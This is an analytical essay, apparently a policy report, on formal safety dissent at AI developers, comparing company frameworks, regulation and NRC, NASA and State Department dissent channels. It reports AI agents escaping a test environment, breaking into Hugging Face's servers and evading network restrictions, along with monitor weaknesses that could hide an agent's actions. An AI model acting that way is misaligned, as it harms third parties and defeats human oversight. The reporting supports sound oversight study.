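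Formal technical standards would be the closest equivalent to an engineering design code, but the main ones deal with management. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, issued in 2023, covers how an organisation governs its use of AI. An auditor can certify that a company has a process for assessing risk, but the standard does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much. The AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice until European bodies publish a harmonised standard, which gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the kind of outside review it wants for its risk reports.

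| Text | What it could settle | What it leaves to judgement | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Whether the company followed its own procedures | Whether a model has met a threshold, whether the tests are good enough, what risk is acceptable | The board, in consultation with the trust |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Which abilities trigger safeguards | Whether a model has those abilities, and whether the safeguards are enough | The company |
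| EU code of practice | Whether a company has measurable risk tiers | Where the tiers should begin | The European Commission's AI Office can arrange a revision |
| SB 53 | How large a harm counts as catastrophic, and whether a company follows its framework | Whether the framework is good enough | The legislature, but each developer can change its own framework |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company has a process for managing AI | All five questions | The two international standards bodies |

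AI developers therefore do have written standards, contrary to the premise, but these are weak in two ways. Most thresholds need judgement to apply, and the employer writes them. No text in the table settles how likely a catastrophe is. Disagreement among experts only partly explains why the standards are weak. Anthropic gave other reasons for loosening its rules, including that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that its competitors might not adopt similar rules.

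### What staff can contest

Anthropic's policy includes a process that closely resembles a resolution channel. Staff can report "potential noncompliance", anonymously if they wish, and can choose who receives the report. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed breach, record its findings, and protect the person who reported it. The board receives quarterly updates.

This process is for breaches of the policy, and whether it would help an employee who thinks the chief executive has misjudged a threshold is unclear. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer are authorized to make that judgment, so getting it wrong may not be a breach. An employee who thinks the threshold itself is too high has an even weaker claim, because the company is complying with a rule that she considers inadequate.

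Anthropic also invites disagreement before it finishes a risk report, by asking staff for feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. This feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then to the board and the trust. An employee could use this process to argue that a test doesn't measure the hazard or that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy does not entitle her to a reply or a ruling, so the process is only a reporting channel. The trust can ask for an outside review, but an employee cannot demand one.

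The company's annual outside audit doesn't fill the gap, since it checks procedure and "not substantive outcomes".

OpenAI's 2025 framework is a little broader on paper. Employees can raise concerns about violations or about how the company carries out the policy, but OpenAI promises to investigate only possible violations. Under SB 53, Google and other large developers must also run an anonymous channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. An employee could therefore use it to dissent about a hazard that the company's policy does not mention, though nobody would have to rule on the dissent.

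The EU code comes closest to recognising dissent as such. It lists staff being able to challenge decisions about serious risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but it doesn't specify who must answer a challenge, or how.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The best-documented recent dispute over a threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that better models help build their successors faster, until dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true:

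- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

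Anthropic defines a doubling of progress as two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these equal a 9-fold increase in computing power. Two such years equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the developer achieves that in one year. If computing power still only triples, the methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement.

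Doubling progress is therefore much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that if labour and computing power matter equally, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times as much labour. An employee could be right that AI has made her colleagues five times as productive even if her managers are right that progress has not doubled.

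Even with this much detail, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", in Anthropic's words. Anthropic has revised it repeatedly since adding it in 2024, including twice between April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that steady progress does not count even if it would have been much slower without AI, which earlier versions had left unclear.

#### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on it, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

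The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

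METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it disagreed about the threshold, which it called an early warning, and said these models might already have crossed it. The threshold was still useful because it gave METR a specific claim to check, and METR could show that the public wording was more confident than the private analysis.

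METR had been more critical of the first risk report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of the model was poor evidence because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. It also thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

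#### Measuring the speed-up

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. On 5 November, it published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

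This range makes the threshold of 2 much less decisive than it looks. A gauge with the same relative spread might read a pressure vessel's 9-millimetre wall as anything from about 5 to 13 millimetres. The engineer and her managers could agree on the minimum thickness and still not know whether the vessel met it.

The policy leaves other choices open too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. But the policy calls for a baseline without significant help from AI, so someone has to decide when that help became significant. Researchers also disagree about the value of indirect evidence. Thomas Kwa of METR modelled what the growth in Anthropic's code output implies about the speed of its research, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and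 conclusion.

Outsiders had not expected such a large effect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A panel that deferred to outside experts in the spring might well have dismissed a researcher who said progress was about to double. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning about it.

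#### The missing evidence

The public cannot properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described this evidence as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible because details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to a competitor and might worsen the problem METR was investigating.

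Full access would not have settled the dispute, because METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Still, both the dissenter and anyone ruling on the dissent would need to see that evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy promised complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. The company now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives other staff a version with minimal redactions. An employee who receives the redacted version might contest a conclusion without seeing some of the evidence behind it.

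#### Meeting the threshold by expectation

At the start of November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra gave her personal view, based on reading the public report alongside the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence.

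On 10 November, the company amended its filing to state that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in a document about its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the amended filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

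The words "observe or expect" allow this. They are sensible in a safety rule, since a warning that comes only after progress has doubled may come too late. But they also make the threshold partly a question about the future. If an employee had claimed in August that the company would soon meet the threshold, measurement could not have proved or disproved her claim, and both she and her managers would have had to defend a forecast.

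Anthropic's decision has practical effects, although it does not automatically stop development. The policy now treats models that cross the threshold as "highly capable". At least one outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers such a model if the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The policy also links the threshold to stronger security and much closer monitoring of the company's own AI development. A dissenter who was right about the threshold in August could have caused some of these measures to take effect earlier.

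### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. They followed an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had allowed two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

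The three gave their account in posts on X and in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they published on 8 October. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

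Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, wrote that OpenAI gave a different reason for firing her, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. All three denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

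OpenAI rejected this. In its published finding, it said a thorough investigation had shown that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

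OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals, so outsiders can't check either account against the company's rules. The finding concerned the handling of information, and the public accounts do not establish why the company chose dismissal.

The two sides were closer on safety policy than on the dismissals. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, to honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to protect open discussion. The company replied that it agreed. The researchers worried that it might not follow these recommendations, and in particular that it might use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access.

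OpenAI cited a written rule, but the two sides still gave different accounts of what had happened. If Korbak's description is accurate, he received less explanation than the NRC must give an employee whose DPO it rejects, although the DPO process excludes personnel matters such as dismissals. SB 53 also might not have protected talking to METR, because it covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but does not list outside evaluators.

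## Whether protected dissent becomes noise or a veto

According to the fifth premise, formal dissent inside AI developers will become noise or a veto. There is little direct evidence, because none of the developers described above promises its staff a ruling when they disagree about a hazard. Simple arithmetic can still show what would have to go wrong, and older dissent channels give some idea of whether it does.

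### What a panel's mistakes do

Suppose staff at an AI developer file 40 formal dissents a year, and a panel reviews them all. Four are right, meaning that the danger is real and managers have missed it, and the other 36 are wrong. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an accurate panel upholds 90 per cent of sound dissents and 10 per cent of unsound ones. A weak panel, perhaps because it has no clear test to apply, upholds 60 per cent of sound dissents and 40 per cent of unsound ones.

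| Average per year | Accurate panel | Weak panel |
|---|---|---|
| Sound dissents upheld, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Unsound dissents upheld, out of 36 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| All dissents upheld | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| Share of upheld dissents that are right | 1 in 2 | 1 in 7 |

Even the accurate panel is wrong about half the dissents it upholds, because unsound dissents are so much more common to begin with.

The weak panel's rulings still give managers some information. Before any ruling, a dissent has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. That chance rises to 1 in 7 if the panel upholds the dissent and falls to about 1 in 15 if the panel rejects it. Rulings made by coin toss would be pure noise, because the chance would stay at 1 in 10 either way.

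The result also depends on what leaders do with the rulings. If they ignore the panel, dissent is noise however accurate the panel is. If they stop work whenever the panel upholds a dissent, the weak panel gives dissenters something close to a veto, since an unsound objection has a 40 per cent chance of stopping a project.

A codified standard could make a weak panel more accurate, at least in disputes over compliance. Managers could also settle some dissents through informal discussion before they reach the panel. If they settled half of the 36 unsound dissents this way, the weak panel would uphold 9.6 dissents a year instead of 16.8, and 1 in 4 of those would be right instead of 1 in 7. The risk is that some people would also drop sound objections after these discussions.

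### When stopping is worth the cost

Stopping work has a certain cost and an uncertain benefit. Call the cost of the delay C. The halt does some good only if the dissenter is right, which has probability p. If she is right, continuing would cause harm H, and the halt prevents a share r of it. The expected benefit is therefore p × r × H, and stopping is worthwhile when

p × r × H > C

Suppose a delay costs $50 million and would prevent half the harm. If the accurate panel upholds a dissent, p is one half, so the harm must exceed $50 million ÷ (½ × ½), or $200 million, for the delay to be worthwhile. If the weak panel upholds it, p is one seventh and the harm must exceed $700 million. With no panel, p is one tenth and the harm must exceed $1 billion.

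H is the expected harm if the dissenter is right, not the worst case. If a researcher is right that a model is dangerous, and that means a 1 in 20 chance of a $10 billion disaster, H is $500 million. The company should then stop if the accurate panel has upheld her dissent, but not if only the weak one has.

Over a year, the four possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Halts per year | Net benefit if H is $300 million | Net benefit if H is $3 billion |
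|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every dissent | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Stop when the accurate panel upholds | 7.2 | $180 million | $5.04 billion |
| Stop when the weak panel upholds | 16.8 | −$480 million | $2.76 billion |
| Stop for every objection | 40 | −$1.4 billion | $4 billion |

At $300 million, a company with a weak panel would do better to ignore dissent than to stop whenever the panel told it to. At $3 billion, even giving every dissenter a veto would be better than relying on the weak panel, because rejecting a sound dissent is so expensive. The veto would lose this advantage if people filed many more objections once they knew objecting worked. With four sound dissents a year, the veto would stop paying for itself at 120 objections.

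AI differs most from the chemical plant in the size of the possible harm. Engineers can estimate the worst that a bursting pressure vessel could do, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether their technology could cause human extinction. If a dissenter alleges harm of $1 trillion, a halt costing $50 million is justified under the formula even if she has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Anyone willing to allege a large enough catastrophe would then have a veto in practice. This is probably the best reason to take the fifth premise seriously. To prevent such a veto, a panel has to examine the alleged harm as critically as it examines the evidence that the dissenter is right.

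Managers can exaggerate too, for example by claiming that any delay will hand the lead to a reckless competitor. If a competitor would build the same dangerous system anyway, r may also be small, because a halt at one company would prevent little of the harm. But pausing one training run for a day costs far less than delaying a product by a month, and if C is $5 million, every break-even figure above falls by 90%.

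### How many people file

Protection from reprisal makes dissent less risky, so it could attract people with weak objections. If unsound dissents rose from 36 a year to 96 while sound ones stayed at 4, only about a quarter of the dissents that the accurate panel upheld would be sound.

The NRC has had no such flood of filings. POGO counted a little over three DPOs and almost 15 non-concurrences a year there between 2010 and 2018. The agency had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees in that period, so this was roughly one filing a year for every 200 employees. *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a poster from the NRC's Office of Enforcement, charts yearly filings on scales that end at 10 DPOs and 25 non-concurrences, so even the busiest years shown were manageable.

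These low numbers are only partly reassuring, because many NRC employees did not trust the protection. In a 2015 survey, a fifth of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In a 2013 survey of people who had used the NCP, three quarters of respondents said it had led to a worse performance rating. A company that gave its staff more confidence might receive more dissents of both kinds. But former officials at various agencies told POGO that people may file rarely because they can disagree comfortably in less formal ways.

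The NRC probably could not handle many more DPOs the same way. Most DPOs filed between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, longer than the recommended 120. If staff filed 40 a year, the agency would have to fill about 120 seats on three-person panels. An AI developer that expected dozens of dissents would need a quicker process for minor ones.

POGO found that changes to policies, clarifications of existing ones and commendations for dissenters were "not uncommon results" of dissents at the NRC. Managers were evidently able to use some of these dissents, so the dissents have not been mere noise either, though the finding doesn't establish how many were sound.

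### "Churn" at NASA

Engineers at NASA's Goddard centre have a name for disagreement that wastes time without settling anything. In their 2023 seminar, Hyde and colleagues called it "churn" and described three ways it can happen:

- People strongly disagree about a technical issue but nobody files a formal dissent in good time, or the threat of filing one delays decisions.
- Managers accept a technical risk, but the disagreement continues to fester because nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution.
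- Someone files a dissent and receives a ruling from a sufficiently senior manager, but still objects to the risk.

They said that disagreements most commonly festered without a filing. They gave no figures, and their slides reflect experience at one NASA centre. But if they are right, much of the noise comes from disputes that never enter the formal process. An organisation could then reduce noise by making disputes easier to file, so that someone has to rule on them.

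The threat of filing is closer to a veto. A project manager at NASA may legally be free to proceed, but a formal dissent can take months to resolve. Nigel Packham, a safety manager at NASA's Johnson centre, told the agency's news service in 2016 that the two cases he had helped with took between four and seven months, according to POGO. A manager with a launch date might prefer to give way, even to a weak objection. Overriding a written dissent also leaves a record that could end the manager's career if the dissenter turns out to be right.

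Technical standards do not seem to remove the informal power that comes with a formal objection. NASA has many such standards, and the threat of an objection apparently works there anyway. Managers at the NRC have expressed a similar fear. Troy Pruett, whose dissents concerned the Palo Verde reactor, wrote in 2017 that senior executives had said "DPO's are nuclear bombs".

Goddard's remedy is mediation by the technical authority, which is supposed to seek out people who may disagree and try to settle the matter within the project. The authority must also warn the project manager that a dissent may be coming and explain the dissenter's reasons. Hyde and colleagues added that managers should not dismiss good engineering as churn, which suggests that some had.

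### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel has operated since 1971 without a technical standard. Diplomats use it to contest "substantive foreign policy issues", such as whether to intervene in a war, and the department's leaders cannot settle who is right by consulting a code. If the lack of a standard were enough to produce a flood of objections or a veto, one or the other should have appeared there by now.

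Staff have not overwhelmed the channel with dissent. POGO found that they used it about five to ten times a year on average, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. One person accounted for part of that surge, so a single determined employee can noticeably raise the numbers when volume is low. In 2017, more than 1,000 employees opposed President Trump's first ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries, but they all signed the same memo, so the department's leaders had only one document to answer.

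The channel has not become a veto either, because its users have no power to delay anything. In response to the 2017 memo, the president's press secretary said the dissenters should "either get with the program or they can go".

The more serious charge is that protected dissent becomes noise. Former diplomats told POGO that responses may only restate the administration's position. Elizabeth Shackelford, who wrote a book about the channel, thought it was more like a shredder than a suggestion box. A few messages did reach people who could use them. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a security specialist, proposed giving his bureau a larger role in vetting visa applicants. The department's leaders did not engage with his main concerns, but his bureau used some of his recommendations as talking points in meetings with National Security Council officials.

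The channel's weak results are hard to blame on the missing standard, because the department also never promised to resolve anything. Its leaders can send a polite reply and do nothing more. A better test would be a dissent that managers investigated properly without a standard to apply. The US Agency for International Development had one in 2013, when José Garzón used its Direct Channel to object that the agency employed too few Hispanic staff. Officials reviewed how they narrowed a very large pool of applicants, found that requiring a master's degree removed a disproportionate share of minority candidates, and changed the requirement. Garzón felt that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat", so he may not have known about its effect.

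The agency could check what the degree requirement did without anyone first agreeing on a rule about fair representation. It needed a factual question it could answer and someone willing to look. Many AI disputes may contain such a question, for example whether a safety test would detect a dangerous ability that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

Technical expertise does not guarantee that a channel will be useful. The Food and Drug Administration's drug centre has detailed scientific rules, but its staff had hardly ever asked for a dissent panel when POGO reviewed it. The Department of Energy guards against noise more directly by requiring a senior official to approve a manager's departure from a dissent panel's recommendations. Managers can still overrule the panel, but they cannot simply ignore it.

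### Where a veto comes from

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A US president is one, because a bill normally needs the president's signature to become law. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution without giving a reason. Both get this power from the decision rule, regardless of any standards for judging a bill or resolution.

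Whether a dissenting engineer has a veto depends on what happens to the pressure vessel when there is no agreement. If it keeps running, she needs her managers' agreement to stop it, so they hold the veto. If it stays shut down until everyone signs, she has a veto herself, even if a code specifies the minimum thickness to the millimetre.

Tsebelis argued that the status quo becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. If ten reviewers all had to approve each AI model release, and each independently objected to 1 release in 20, about 40 per cent of releases would stall (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An AI developer could avoid this by letting reviewers object but giving one executive the final decision.

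NASA's rule that astronauts must consent to a risk to their own lives gives them a real veto. NASA has many technical standards, and it seems to have adopted this rule on purpose, because it is reasonable to let people refuse such a risk.

Many industries also let ordinary workers stop a job. At Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The assembly line stops only if they have not fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have required companies to let anyone on a facility stop work that poses an imminent risk or danger. That covers anything someone could reasonably expect to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

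This stop-work authority is close to a veto at first, since the work stops before anyone has judged whether the worker is right. The offshore rules also give her only an open-textured standard, because applying "reasonably" requires judgement. But she cannot keep the work stopped, because a designated person on the facility decides when the danger is over and must record the decision to resume.

Stop-work authority can also fail if workers are afraid to use it or don't recognise the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed 11 people.

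The missing standard still matters because the default outcome prevails more often when nobody can show who is right. The gap in Challenger's launch criteria hurt the engineers who wanted to wait, but only because the burden of proof was on them. If NASA had required proof that the launch was safe, the same gap would have helped them. So a missing standard could produce a veto in an AI company only if the company's rules already favoured stopping.

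### How the NRC denies dissenters a veto

The NRC's rules favour carrying on. An employee who files a DPO can win over the panel and still lose, has to carry out the final decision, and cannot file again without significant new information. The NRC directive also limits her in less obvious ways:

- Nothing in it suspends the contested position while a panel reviews it.
- She cannot add new issues on appeal.
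- While the case is open, staff may share its records only with people who need to know, and may not use them to influence the panel or the decision-maker.

The employee states on the form whether she thinks there is an immediate danger to the public. If she thinks there is, the manager of the dissent programme alerts senior officials, who can intervene before the panel reports. The employee can ask for an emergency stop, but someone with authority has to order it.

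None of these rules depends on a technical standard, and an AI developer could copy all of them. But under these rules, the decision on a dissent can come too late to matter. At Palo Verde, the 62-day extension ended in mid-February 2017, but the NRC did not decide Pruett's dissents until June. Even if he had won, r would have been zero, because the period he was worried about had already passed. A process that never stops work needs to be fast when the risk is temporary, and the NRC's goal of 135 business days would be too slow for many decisions about releasing an AI model.

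### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work several times in 2026. These halts show what a temporary stop can involve at an AI company, but none of them began with a formal dissent, so they are not evidence about how a dissent process would work.

| When | What prompted it | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face | Use of the most advanced models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
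| By mid-August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model, Astra, might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models, for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. |
| September | An agent escaped its network restrictions | Training and evaluation of the latest models, and their use with tools |

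OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the summer. The company's own written rules partly caused the August slowdown. OpenAI had announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's safety framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Doubt about whether Astra was dangerous was enough to trigger this requirement, although applying the definition of the Critical level takes judgement.

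#### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the amount it was monitoring. The monitoring continues to use that extra power after a pause ends. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

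The pauses cost OpenAI less than a complete halt would have. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the August pause would affect later releases but that the company still expected to launch its next model soon. Beijing Business Daily's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and the service that sells access to OpenAI's models kept running in September. It added that OpenAI would not restart the training run in which the agent had escaped but would begin a new one with more alignment measures, so the company presumably lost some of the work it had already paid for.

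Even a partial pause was commercially awkward. Liu reports that some investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth. The company's revenue had risen 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Such pressure gives managers a reason to overstate the cost of stopping or to restart too soon.

OpenAI used the time in September to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have exploited on other companies' systems. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the agent's escape. In the formula, r depends on work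 like this, because waiting 11 days without changing anything would have delayed the risk but not reduced it.

#### Who can stop and restart the work

OpenAI gives some of its staff a limited form of stop-work authority. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This default makes sense because briefly pausing one activity does little harm, so even a very low chance of real danger can justify it.

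In September, according to Beijing Business Daily, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the incident, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But an automated alert triggers this process, so an employee worried about a training run for reasons the system could not detect would have to persuade someone else to stop it.

OpenAI's August account names the teams that should pause an activity but not the person who can restart it. For larger decisions, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it adopted in 2025. Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board, so neither a safety researcher nor the advisory group has a veto.

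OpenAI's test for resuming training was vague. The company said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Outsiders had little way to check whether that confidence was justified. Liu quotes internet users who asked in August what evidence outsiders could see, and some suspected that a safety pause might be a cover for a training run that had gone badly. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review and found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reported in October that METR and Redwood had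 not verified the fixes.

The default may be changing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless someone had made the case for it, and whoever had to approve the documents would become a veto player. An employee who found a serious error in the documents would have more influence than she has now, even without a formal right to dissent.

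A company that adopts any such rule alone loses ground to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common rules, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing an agreed threshold. If rivals had to stop at the same point, each would lose less by stopping, so dissenters could justify a delay by alleging a smaller harm. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

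## Weighing expert judgements when experts disagree

A dissent panel with no code to consult will usually turn to experts, and in AI safety the experts will probably disagree. Earthquake scientists, statisticians and forecasters have developed methods for handling this kind of disagreement. An AI developer considering one of these methods would want to know whether it can handle a single dissent in a few weeks. Some also require testing the experts on questions with known answers, and some produce a range of probabilities when a manager wants a ruling.

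### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The experts within each study disagreed, and the two studies' average results also differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for such studies in 1997.

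The current version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, dates from 2018. It separates people who argue for a view from people who judge it:

- Proponents argue for a particular model of where earthquakes start or how the ground shakes, and defend it against challenge.
- Resource experts explain a set of data, including its limits, without arguing for any model.
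- Evaluators question both groups and assess the quality of all the data and models. The same people then act as integrators, combining the defensible models into one.
- Peer reviewers follow the study throughout. They do not decide whether they agree with the result, only whether the evaluators have justified it and followed the procedure.

The aim is to capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

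Suppose the evaluators find two defensible models of the shaking at a plant. Under the first, shaking will exceed what the plant can withstand once in 10,000 years on average, and under the second, once in 2,000 years. The evaluators find the first more convincing and give it a weight of 70 per cent. The average yearly chance is then 0.7 × 1/10,000 + 0.3 × 1/2,000, or about 1 in 4,500. A real study combines many such choices in a branching diagram called a logic tree.

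Evaluators may leave a model out if they give written reasons, and they are not supposed to give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to be inclusive. In a dispute at an AI company, the dissenter and her managers could both act as proponents before evaluators who had taken no part in the decision. The evaluators would then give a weak objection no weight and explain why, while a plausible one could affect the result even if they thought it was probably wrong. An NRC dissent panel, by contrast, normally has to choose whether to back the dissenter.

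To guard against bias, the guidelines also recommend that experts see early results only in relative form, so that they cannot steer their model towards a level the plant is known to withstand. An AI developer could similarly ask evaluators to estimate what its model can do before telling them which estimate would cross a threshold.

#### Time and certainty

SSHAC studies come in four levels.

| Level | Who evaluates | Contact with outside experts |
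|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two people, with about two reviewers | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team, with at least two reviewers | Individual conversations |
| 3 | Teams of five or more, with four to seven reviewers | Three workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each building a separate model that a facilitator combines | At least three workshops |

The higher levels are far too slow for most dissents. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked US plants to reassess their earthquake hazard. The owners of Palo Verde and of Diablo Canyon, a Californian plant where an inspector had dissented over contested earthquake science, completed Level 3 studies of nearby earthquake sources in 2015. A National Academies panel that reviewed the original procedure thought the full version cost so much that organisations would use it almost only for major critical facilities.

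Levels 1 and 2 are more promising. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used Level 2 for the narrower question of how the ground beneath a site affects the shaking. Two evaluators, two reviewers and a few interviews might be enough to examine one disputed AI test within weeks, although the guidelines give no durations and nobody seems to have tried it.

SSHAC does not require questions with known answers, which suits AI safety, but this means nobody can check the result directly. The guidelines acknowledge that there is "no quantitative test" to prove that a study has captured the defensible views, and that if there were one, nobody would need the study. Confidence has to come from the quality of the process and the reviewers' endorsement.

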